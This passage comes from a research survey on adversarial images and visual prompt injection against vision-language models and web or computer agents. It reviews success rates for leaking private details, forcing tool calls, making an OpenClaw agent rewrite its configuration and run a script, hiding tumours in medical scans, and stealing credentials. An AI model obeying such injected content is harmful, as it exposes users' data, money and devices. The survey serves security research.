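The evidence on whether a user would notice the attack is mixed. Three graduate students who did not know the attack's internals from their own work judged the answers. They found 37% of answers to questions about the picture natural and reasonable with the attack, compared with 48% without it. For unrelated questions, the figures were 77% and 86%. GPT-4 was given one attacked answer and three normal ones and asked to pick the odd one out. For questions about the picture, it chose the attacked answer 83% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.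 A user has no normal answers for comparison, so the students' ratings are probably the better guide, though the students often disagreed with one another. The altered pictures scored about 0.9 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Fu and colleagues discouraged large changes overall but did not limit the change to each pixel value, so their results have no equivalent of the 4/255 limit.

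### False facts

Bailey and colleagues tested whether images could make a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They asked questions whose answers should change if the tower moved, and judged each answer by hand. One successful image made the model say that the river beside the tower was the Tiber, so the false fact affected related answers too.

The abstract states that "all attack types achieve a success rate of over 80%" and that the attacks need only small changes to the image. In the table, the malicious-link attack exceeds 80% with small changes. The data-theft attack reaches exactly 80% at 4/255 and exceeds it at 16/255. But the false-fact attack exceeds 80% only when there is no limit on changes to the image. It succeeds on 5% of the questions at 8/255 and on none at 4/255.

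With only 20 questions, 85% means 17 successes and 5% means one. If the questions were a random sample of all suitable ones, 17 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Even so, the gap between one success and 17 is too large for chance to explain, so the result still counts against the claim about small changes.

Making a model give one false statement is much easier than making it hold to a falsehood throughout a conversation. This explains the apparent conflict between these results and those of Schlarmann and Hein, whose false vaccination caption succeeded on 83.8% of photographs at 4/255. Their caption was a fixed sentence, while the false fact required a suitable answer to each new question.

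An attacker may need the model to make only one statement, such as the recommendations planted in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks*. At 8/255, the attack had some success with all four targets (a phone, a car, a share and a political party) on all three models tested (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5). The tests included conversations of up to 27 turns, and a trial counted as a failure if the planted message appeared in any earlier answer. The models often invented reasons for the recommendation, even when it was for a car that does not exist. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL.

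### Why 1/255 was enough in only one study

The password caption succeeded on about half of the photographs at 1/255, while the malicious link never succeeded at 1/255 or 2/255. The most likely explanation is the number of prompts each image had to be effective for.

For a given budget, let S(c) be the set of permitted images that make the model produce the target when the user types c. Schlarmann and Hein needed any image from one such set, because they had one prompt. To work on every request, an image for Bailey and colleagues would have to belong to all the sets at once:

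x̂ ∈ S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ)

Each further request either shrinks this intersection or leaves it unchanged. A larger budget adds images to the sets, so they may eventually overlap. The same reasoning applies to the 94% result at 4/255, except that the image only has to be in nearly all of the sets, since it can fail on a few requests.

In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the number of prompts used to prepare an image. They also used OpenFlamingo, and tried to make it answer "unknown" to a variety of questions and instructions at a budget of 16/255. Images prepared for one prompt produced exactly this answer in 22% of tests, compared with 62% for images prepared for ten prompts with the same model and budget. Schlarmann and Hein found a similar limit in later work, when a direct adaptation of their 2023 attack almost always failed on Qwen3-VL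 after the first turn of a conversation.

Other differences probably contributed. The password sentence has four words, and the link sentence has nine. Length may matter, since attacks using the eight-word vaccination sentence succeeded on only 4% of photographs at 1/255, even with a single known prompt. Luo and colleagues found no clear effect of length, but their targets had at most three words. The studies also attacked different models, and only Bailey and colleagues rejected outputs that had extra words around the target. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

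### What full access to a model can show

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful image exists for that model within the stated budget. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, so full access is the right test of the worst case. A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful image exists, because the search may have missed one, as the drop from 80% to 73% in the data-theft results illustrates. Schlarmann and Hein expected higher rates from longer searches, which were not feasible on their full set of photographs.

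The results apply most directly to products built on open models, because an attacker can download the same weights. Training an open model further and keeping the new version secret does not necessarily protect a company's users. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks*, photographs prepared on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had built from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. The researchers tested this only with the share recommendation.

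Bailey and colleagues tested link images on two less similar open models, LLaVA and BLIP-2. No image prepared on one worked on the other. They then prepared one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded in 99.8% of tests on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in 0% on BLIP-2, which they had not used to prepare it.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger study of the same problem, with attacks on more than 40 open models. The attacker was the user, but the method of altering pixels was similar. The images always worked on the models used to prepare them, whether or not the developers had trained the underlying language model to refuse harmful requests. They had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same visual encoder or language model. Preparing an image on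 eight models at once helped only if the eight were near-copies of the target.

Further training of the same model could also stop an image from working. Schaeffer and colleagues prepared an image on an early version of one model, where the score for harmful and helpful answers reached about 87.5%. On a version with three times as much training, the score was about 40%, close to that version's 30% without an attack. But the photographs prepared on Qwen3-VL still worked after other developers trained the model further. It is therefore unclear how much a model has to change before an image stops working.

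Bailey and colleagues argue that a weakness in open models suggests similar weaknesses in closed ones, though finding them might require other methods. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but their experiments cannot show how often attacks would succeed on closed models or on products that alter images before the model reads them. Bailey and colleagues also ran an initial test of added noise and compression, which is discussed later with other defences.

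Under conditions that favour the attacker, these experiments estimate h from the earlier formula, the share of readings in which an image hijacks a susceptible model. They provide little information about p and u, the shares for permissions and for attacks that nobody stops. Fu and colleagues showed that a model would write the command to delete someone's email, but their experiment had no mailbox and no user who might have intervened.

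## Tests on commercial models

Attackers cannot download the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they have two main ways to prepare an image against these models. They can compute pixel changes on open models and hope the changes also work on the commercial ones, or they can write text in the image and refine it by testing each version on the commercial model. Pixel changes work on commercial models when the attacker only wants the model to misdescribe the image. They have almost always failed to cause harms that depend on exact output, such as an unwanted tool call, while text in images has often succeeded.

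### Private data and unwanted tool calls

Chen and colleagues tried both approaches under the same conditions on three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three open ones. In each test, an honest user asked a question about a scanned document, and the attacker could change only its image. The researchers used 100 documents and questions from a public collection in two scenarios.

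In the first scenario, the model's hidden instructions contained personal details of an invented person, such as health conditions and financial events, and told the model not to reveal them. The attacker wanted one particular detail, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if that detail appeared anywhere in the answer. They used ten invented people and ten details for each.

In the second scenario, the model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. The attacker wanted the model to call this tool, for example to pay a bill. The model counted as hijacked only if its call had the right function name and every detail was correct. Describing the call or writing program code for it did not count, because no software would have acted on that text.

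| Method | Attacker's goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (best of three methods) | Personal detail | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Pixel changes (best of three methods) | Tool call | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Plain written instructions | Personal detail | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain written instructions | Tool call | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Chen and colleagues' own method | Personal detail | 90% | 99% | 99% |
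| Chen and colleagues' own method | Tool call | 47% | 47% | 85% |

Two of the three pixel methods came from earlier papers and could handle only small images. To check whether image size was the problem, the researchers built a third method that could handle larger images, used three open models at once and set no limit on how much the pixels could change. It never succeeded on a commercial model.

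Plain written instructions had weak results even though these models read text in images very well. An earlier study, *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reported much higher rates, with GPT-4-turbo following instructions in photographs in up to 64% of cases. But as Chen and colleagues point out, those tests included no user task that competed with the instructions. When a model has a clear question to answer, it can treat the words in a document as part of the document.

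Chen and colleagues' own method also writes text in the image, and uses a second language model to revise that text based on the target's answers. It succeeded at least 82% of the time for both goals on the three open models.

The personal-data scenario covers only part of a data theft, because the detail appears in the answer to the honest user, who presumably knows it already. The attacker still needs a way to see that answer, such as a chat channel that both can read or one of the data leak routes that Willison describes. The tool-call scenario is closer to actual harm, since software would normally carry out a correct call.

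### What the success rates measure

For each case, the attack could run for up to 50 rounds with 32 versions of the text in each, or 1,600 queries in total. It stopped as soon as one version worked. The 47% for GPT-5.5 means the search found a working image in 47 of 100 cases, though most of the images it tried did not work. Successful searches typically took 17 rounds on Claude Opus 4.7 and 12 on GPT-5.5, which is several hundred queries. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first round was often enough.

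The researchers also tested the models without this trial and error, using text that had worked in earlier attacks. The success rate for tool calls was 6% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but 75% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. To reach the higher rates that trial and error achieved on Claude and GPT, an attacker has to send many suspicious images, which costs money and might attract the developer's attention.

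In the main tests, the attacker also knew the user's question, which someone who leaves an image on a website usually does not. The researchers therefore put text prepared for one document on another and had the user ask a different question. The tool-call attack then worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another test, the attacker prepared images against Claude Opus 4.7 without access to the user's model. These images worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro (43% and 46% of the original success rates). These lower rates are a better guide to the danger from a stranger's image, and they are still high for an attack that could make a payment.

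An attack with a zero in the table may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is r, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when r is about 3%, so 100 failures cannot rule out a success rate of one or two percent. At that rate, the attack would succeed about 10,000 to 20,000 times if models read the image a million times.

Chen and colleagues always placed the image in the user's message, as happens when a person uploads a file to a chat assistant. An agent that browses the web may instead receive a screenshot as tool output, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions from tools than to those from users. The researchers expect their attack to be less effective in that case but did not test it. Newer models have replaced all three commercial models, so the exact percentages describe systems that many people no longer use.

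### A message and an image sent to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own devices and connect to chat services. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a channel on Discord, a chat service where strangers can often post. The attacker, an untrusted member of the channel, could send the agent a text message and an image. The agent had explicit instructions not to obey outside content, and its software marked messages from the channel as untrusted.

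The goal was to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files. OpenClaw reads these files each time it starts and treats them as trusted instructions, so a single added sentence could permit something the owner had never allowed, such as running commands from a particular website. The tests covered 100 such changes. An attack counted as successful only if the tool call was exactly right and the agent wrote nothing else that might have alerted a person.

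| Model | Text message only | Text message and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The text-only attacks failed on GPT-5.5 even after 1,600 steps of revision. The combined attack used a simple, fixed text message, and the researchers revised only the image. The image therefore seems to have made most of the difference, but the researchers did not test it alone, so the 90% and 100% results are for the image and text together.

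The researchers then sent one of the images and one text message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed its configuration file and, when the attacker followed up with a request, downloaded and ran a malicious script. This is direct evidence for the malware scenario, which had little support from the image-based incidents in Brodt and colleagues' list. However, a single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would succeed, and this one depended on the owner having connected the agent to a public channel and let it edit its own settings.

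### Do pixel changes transfer?

Chen and colleagues' results for pixel changes seem to contradict several other studies. In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, using images prepared on open models. More recent work has also found high rates on newer models.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. For each of 1,000 pairs of unrelated pictures, they changed the pixels of the first picture by at most 16/255 so that open visual encoders would give it vectors similar to those of the second. They then asked a commercial model for a short description of the altered picture and another of the second. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0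 to 1. The attack counted as a success if the score was at least 0.5, which roughly means that both descriptions had the same main subject.

By this measure, in August 2026 the attack succeeded on 56% to 61% of pictures with three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% with Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 2025 attack had become much less effective by then, but better methods made up much of the difference. In Jia and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.5, the 2025 attack succeeded only 29% of the time, while their own method reached 70%.

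Some of these images also work on the websites where people ordinarily use the models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows conversations in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. These selected examples show that the image processing on these websites does not always remove the changes, but not how often the attack works.

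An attacker who gets a model to describe an image wrongly achieves far less than one who gets it to output a malicious link or call a tool. The attacker chooses a target picture, and the model describes the altered image roughly as if it were that picture. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a 76.5% success rate for this attack on Claude 4.7, but the pixel changes in Chen and colleagues' tests never produced a correct tool call or a personal detail on Claude Opus 4.7.

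*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to make a model produce a sentence chosen by the attacker. The attack hides the sentence in an image using faint lettering and computed pixel changes, which together alter each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range. It succeeded in 53% to 82% of tests on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but in 2% to 8% of tests on Claude 4.5.

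Ding and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the similarity between the model's output and the target text was above 0.3. In one set of tests, the model was asked to describe a photograph and the attacker wanted it to recommend a web search. The attack succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4o, but the average similarity was only 0.34, so many of the successes may have resembled the target sentence only loosely. When the attacker wanted a fixed wrong answer to science questions, the success rate on GPT-4o was 82% and the average similarity was 0.82, which would fit the model giving almost exactly the chosen answer in most cases and something unrelated in the rest. Pixel changes can therefore sometimes make a commercial model produce a short, fixed phrase. Chen and colleagues tested two published methods, including this one, on newer models. Ding and colleagues' method succeeded at most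 10% of the time in those tests because the output had to be exact.

### Success in a "black-box" test on open models

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, report a success rate of 66% "in the black-box setting" for an attack called CrossMPI. The attacker wants the model to answer a different question from the one the user asked. For example, the user asks whether a photograph contains any cutlery, and the model names a sheep, as if the user had asked which animal the photograph shows. The attacker knows the user's question and the original photograph in advance.

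The attacker did not use the target models' weights, but all six targets were open models and none was a commercial product. Five were older models, and the attack transferred well among most of these. On one set of photographs, images prepared on one version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded more than 90% of the time on another version and on three other older models. The same images succeeded 8% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, which is newer and has a different design. Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer is stronger between models with similar designs.

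The 66% is an average over the six models and three sets of photographs, counting only the best source model for each combination. An attacker who cannot test images on the target would not know which source to choose. On BLIP-2, for example, the success rate for one set of photographs ranged from 9% to 96% depending on the source. Even with the best source, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in only 13% to 29% of tests.

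A change in the question is also hard to separate from a change in how the model interprets the image. On Qwen2.5-VL, an older method that makes the encoder treat a photograph as a picture of a cat did better than CrossMPI on one set of photographs (56% against 29%). Some of CrossMPI's successes may likewise occur because the model takes the photograph to show an animal and mentions it.

### Why the studies disagree

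As described earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues found little transfer even between open models. The exceptions were among models with identical starting weights, some of which the researchers trained on additional data. An image prepared on one of these models raised the score for harmful and helpful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, still well below the score on the model it was made for. The image had no effect on another model with the same starting weights whose training had an extra stage. The researchers noted that their failure to find transferable images does not prove that none exist.

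Zhang and colleagues, who created the images that make a model add a link to otherwise useful answers, also tried to use images to slant a model's answers. This could help someone spread propaganda, because the user still gets a relevant answer. On three open models, between 15% and 45% of answers to the altered images had a Republican or Democratic slant, while none of the answers to the unaltered images did.

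Zhang and colleagues tested transfer only for the tone of the answers. With images prepared on one version of MiniGPT-4, the share of positive answers on LLaVA rose from 13% to 47%. On GPT-4o, the share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23% with images meant to make answers positive. Images meant to make answers negative were followed by a rise in negative answers from 5% to 6%. With images meant to make answers neutral, the share of neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but GPT-4o already answered neutrally most of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may process images differently before reading them or may have a different kind of encoder.

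The studies differ in what the attacker wants, which models they attack and what they count as success:

| Study | Attacker's goal | Target models | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Description of another picture | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 56–81% |
| Ding and colleagues | A chosen sentence | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 | Similarity above 0.3 | 53–82% |
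| Ding and colleagues | A chosen sentence | Claude 4.5 | Similarity above 0.3 | 2–8% |
| Chen and colleagues, pixel changes only | A personal detail or a tool call | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Exact detail or exact call | 0–10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer to another question | Five older open models | Model follows the attacker's question | 27–96% |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer to another question | Qwen2.5-VL (open) | Model follows the attacker's question | 13–29% |
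| Schaeffer and colleagues | Help with harmful requests | More than 40 open models | Score for harmful and helpful answers | Little or no effect, except on very similar models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Positive or negative tone | GPT-4o | Share of answers with that tone | Almost no effect |

The attacker's goal probably has the most effect on whether an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on the number of outputs a model can produce. A program that sorts pictures into K categories has only K possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible answers of L tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and an answer of 20 tokens, this is 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰. Many different answers count as a description of a dog, but only one or a few count as a particular tool call. Small differences between the attacker's model and the target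 can easily change a token, and one wrong token is enough to make the call fail. The explanation is untested, but it fits the high success rates for descriptions, the mixed rates for short sentences and the very low rates for tool calls.

Whether descriptions transfer probably also depends on the visual encoder. Commercial models may have learned to recognise objects in much the same way as the open encoders attackers use to prepare their images. What a model does with the objects it recognises depends on its later training, which differs more between companies.

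For an honest user of a commercial assistant, the main danger from invisible pixel changes is that the assistant will describe a picture wrongly. This could seriously mislead a shop that uses a model to check product photographs, for example. There is much less evidence that such changes can make a current commercial model produce a working phishing link or send out private data.

### Missed tumours in medical images

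Written instructions in an image can also make a model give false information, which could be dangerous in medicine. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. The images included scans, skin photographs, views from inside the digestive tract and tissue under a microscope. The researchers asked four commercial models to describe each image and report any abnormality, with and without an added instruction to call the organ healthy.

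| Model | Tumours missed without the instruction | Tumours missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The right-hand column combines three kinds of attack. The instruction was either typed alongside the image, written in the image itself, or placed in a different image that the model received just before. The third kind was generally less harmful, but it means one tampered picture might affect how a model reads a patient's other, untouched scans.

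Some instructions in the images were so small or faint that a person could easily overlook them. These worked about as well as clearly visible ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models.

Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of the tumours, which were easy to see, so a hospital could not have relied on these models for diagnosis. The study is also small, and its models date from 2024. But the attack needed no computation and no access to the model's weights, and it produced a simple false answer that a busy doctor might accept.

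The attacker would need access to the image before it gets to the model. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, on a disc or through a server, with varying levels of protection. A malicious browser extension could also alter a request on its way to the company that runs the model. In either case, a doctor looking at the original scan could still see the tumour, and the researchers recommend that people continue to check every critical decision.

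## Tests on agents in simulated websites and computers

Most of the experiments described so far ended when a model produced an answer or a tool call. To steal a document, however, an agent may have to open a page, find the file, attach it to a message and press "send", and it can fail at any of these steps. To observe the whole sequence, researchers test agents on copies of websites and on computers that they can reset afterwards, so that no real person's files are deleted or bank statements leaked.

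Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) explain in *RedTeamCUA* that tests on live websites can harm real users, while simplified tests without a working interface may miss dangers that appear only in ordinary use. For their own tests, they connected a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site.

The results also depend on the form in which an agent receives a page. Some agents see only screenshots. Others also read text taken from the page's code, often as an accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the page's buttons, links and other elements. These agents can receive an instruction on the page as ordinary text, so their mistakes are weaker evidence about the risks of images.

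### Pop-ups, messages and posts

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) showed deceptive pop-ups to agents running on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents worked on 50 easy tasks in OSWorld, a simulated desktop, and 72 tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of working copies of websites. When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked it in 86% of steps on average, and the lowest rate for any model was 62%.

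These percentages are of steps, not tasks. A pop-up appeared whenever the screen had room for one, and clicking it did nothing, so an agent could click pop-ups repeatedly during a single task. On the desktop, the agents completed at most 10% of their tasks with pop-ups, compared with up to 58% without. On the websites, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 49% of its tasks with pop-ups and 50% without.

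In the main test, the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When the pop-ups didn't use this knowledge, agents clicked them in 1% to 90% of steps, depending on the pop-up and the agent. For agents that also read the page's code, the pop-ups included a text description that a person would not normally see. When the researchers left this description blank, the click rate fell from 92% to 68% on the desktop and from 62% to 43% on the websites, so the visible pop-up had a large effect even without the hidden text.

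*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that go further than getting an agent to click. Its 306 test cases used imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, a pop-up, chat message or email contained an instruction unrelated to the user's request, such as to find a file with bank details and copy the details into a form. Two of the eight agents ran on Claude models and could control a whole computer. The other six could only use a browser, with access to a Google Drive account created for the tests.

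Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. On 100 records that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. The table gives results for three of the agents, with attempts before the slash and completed tasks after it.

| Imitated site | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | GPT-5, browser only |
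|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% / 31.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% / 36.7% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 84.2% |
| BBC News | 19.4% / 16.7% | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 96.5% |
| Messenger | 59.0% / 46.2% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 80.0% / 76.7% |
| Email | 38.5% / 37.2% | 41.7% / 36.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's training and additional safeguards for the lower rates of the whole-computer agents. That may be right, but the browser agents also had different malicious tasks to carry out and could read the instruction as text in the page's code. The whole-computer agents worked from screenshots, so their results are better evidence of how words on a screen affect an agent.

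The user's request made a large difference. On the email service, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying to emails already involves sending messages, so an instruction to send another may seem like part of the task.

The attackers in *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) had less control over the page, because they could only post as ordinary members on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The study combined 21 attacker goals with two user requests for each site and two forms of message, for 84 cases. The posts were ordinary text, but the agents running on Claude saw them only in screenshots, so for those agents they were visual prompt injections.

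Depending on the model and its safeguards, agents began the attacker's task in 17% to 86% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. Without an added warning in its instructions, the agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet began the task in 54% of cases and achieved the goal in 4%, or three out of 84. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", because many agents got lost partway through the task. One of the screenshot agents completed only 2% of a set of harder ordinary tasks on the same sites, with no attacker involved.

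In the same study, GPT-4o began the attacker's task in 32% of cases when it had only a text version of the page, and in 43% when it also had a screenshot with numbered labels.

An agent's inability to carry out an attack is poor protection, because agents improve. Liao and colleagues tested 864 cases in which a post, chat message or shared file tried to make an agent damage the user's computer or leak its files. In their more realistic tests, where the agent had to do the whole task from the beginning, attacks achieved their goal 83% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% with Claude Opus 4.6, which has stronger safeguards. These were again text posts, and the researchers chose user requests that suited the attacker's message, so the rates apply to conditions that favour the attacker.

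Other tests of capable models produced much lower figures. In *It's a TRAP!*, instructions placed in interface elements diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 looks fairly robust in this benchmark but almost defenceless on three of the five sites in another.

### One picture on an otherwise honest page

A seller on a shopping site usually cannot create pop-ups but can upload a product photo. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) created 200 tasks on VisualWebArena to test such an attacker in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. The attacker altered one picture, which took up less than 5% of the page, changing its pixel values by at most 16/256 of their range. The attacker tried to make the agent misjudge a detail such as an item's colour or price, or make it choose the item, add it to the cart or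 leave a review.

The attack succeeded in up to 67% of tasks against an agent running on GPT-4V. A small open model captioned each image for the agent, and the attacker had that model's weights. With the same captioning model, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 31% of tasks. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, so GPT-4o resisted most of them. The rate fell to 19% when GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and to 10% when the agent used no captions. The 67% rate therefore mostly reflects the weakness of the captioning model, which anyone could download.

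Adding a component that checks the agent's work can help or hurt. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator that reviewed the agent's actions and could make it try again. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time without the evaluator, 25% when it received an accurate caption, and 36% when the tampered picture misled it too.

Two studies from 2026 report much higher success rates for attackers who control one picture. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) took saved screenshots from 137 real websites and altered an area of about 300 by 300 pixels that showed an advert or a merchant's content. Across 163 tasks, they tried to make the agent choose a particular next action, such as clicking a button in the advert.

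Most of the tests used SeeAct, an open web agent that works in two stages. It first describes the next action in words, then selects the page element to act on. With four small open models, the description matched the attacker's choice in 95% to 98% of tasks. The agent went on to select exactly the right element in 70% to 97%. In OpenClaw, a browser add-on with one of the same models chose the attacker's action 98.5% of the time. (A different study with the same name, *MIRAGE* (2026), tested five agents on ten mobile apps and found all of them vulnerable, but didn't measure how often the agents failed without an attack.)

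*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only when the browser clicked the attacker's item, whereas *MIRAGE* did not require a browser to carry out the action. The study used six small open models and 2,250 tasks, of which 1,710 took place on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and the rest on VisualWebArena. Without an attack, the agent completed every task by choosing a different item.

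Changes of at most 16/255 to one picture led the agent to click the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, on the page layouts for which the researchers had prepared the picture. When the item moved or had new neighbours, the rate usually fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and by 5 to 8 points on the home services site. The picture seldom affected users whose requests had nothing to do with the item, as the agent chose it in at most 3% of those cases.

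Han and colleagues also let SeeAct continue after the click. It completed the attacker's purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of tasks, compared with a click rate of 90.0%. After choosing the wrong item, the agent generally carried on with the task as usual. Of the 265 runs that stopped after the click, 43% stopped because the site required a login and 32% because a pop-up was in the way. The agent lost track of what it was doing in only 9%.

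An altered picture can also make an agent run commands, at least under conditions that favour the attacker. In *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents running on five small open models visited a web page with a large altered picture, 700 by 500 pixels, while doing a harmless task. The attacker wanted them to type a command that would copy private files, change settings, delete a folder or stop a service. The intended change occurred in 20.3% of 600 runs. In some of these runs, the agent carried on with the user's task after running the malicious command, so the user might have received a normal result.

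### From a click to a completed attack

*AgentHijack* measured three outcomes separately. The model's output contained the full target command in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer changed as the attacker intended in 20.3%. An article could accurately call any of these the success rate, although the largest is about four times the smallest. The other studies have similar gaps.

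| Study and agent | Earlier event | Rate | Later event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yu and Yang, average | Clicks a pop-up | 86% of steps | Reaches a harmful page | Not tested |
| Cao and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the imitation of Booking.com | Attempts the attacker's task | 59% | Completes it | 37% |
| Cao and colleagues, UI-TARS on the imitation of Amazon | Attempts the attacker's task | 79% | Completes it | 0% |
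| Evtimov and colleagues, OpenAI o1 | Begins the attacker's task | 86% | Achieves the goal | 17% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with helper | Caption carries the attacker's text | 92% | Achieves the goal | 31% |
| Dai and colleagues, Llama 3.2 | Describes the attacker's action | 95% | Selects the exact page element | 70% |
| Han and colleagues, SeeAct | Clicks the attacker's item | 90% | Completes the purchase or booking | 87% |

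The gap between trying to follow a malicious instruction and succeeding is small when the remaining steps are ones the agent would have taken anyway, as when buying the wrong guitar takes the same clicks as buying the right one. It is large when the attack requires several unusual steps or the agent is weak. UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate computers, tried to obey most of the malicious instructions on the imitation of Amazon but completed none. The earlier formula for harmful outcomes had no separate term for an agent that tries and fails, though for weak agents this possibility can matter more than any of the terms in the formula.

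The definition of success also changes how strong older attacks appear. Dai and colleagues repeated the pop-up attack on small open models and required the agent to select one particular element. The attack succeeded in 4% to 10% of tasks, while the original study reported click rates of 62% to 100%. Han and colleagues tested the attack by Wu and colleagues on VisualWebArena with another small model, counted only real clicks on the chosen item, and found that it succeeded in about 9% of cases. The models and goals also differed, so the definition does not explain the whole drop.

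In most of the scenarios from the threat analysis, even a real click does no harm by itself. An agent that visits an attacker's page and then leaves may expose nothing. Data is stolen only when it reaches someone who should not have it, and a computer is infected only when harmful software runs.

### Results by type of harm

**Downloads and harmful commands.** None of the pop-ups in the pop-up study led to a download, though the study is often relevant to discussions of malware because fake download buttons are a common trick against people. *VPI-Bench* comes closer to testing downloads. In 54 of its 306 cases, the agent was supposed to fetch instructions or a script from the internet and carry them out on the user's computer. The published rates combine these cases with other tasks on the same site, so they don't show how often the 54 attacks succeeded. *AgentHijack* is the clearest evidence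 that an altered picture with no readable instruction can lead to a harmful command, but the commands were short and involved no downloaded malware.

**Credentials.** Some goals in *WASP* would give an attacker lasting access to a user's account, such as making the agent send a new access key to the attacker's website or change the account's email address. In one successful run, the user asked GPT-4o to upvote a post, and it changed the email address in the account settings to the attacker's. One task in *AgentHijack* was to copy a private SSH key, a file that works like a password for logging in to other computers. Copying the key to another folder on the same machine counted as a success, so a real attacker would still have needed a way to get the file out.

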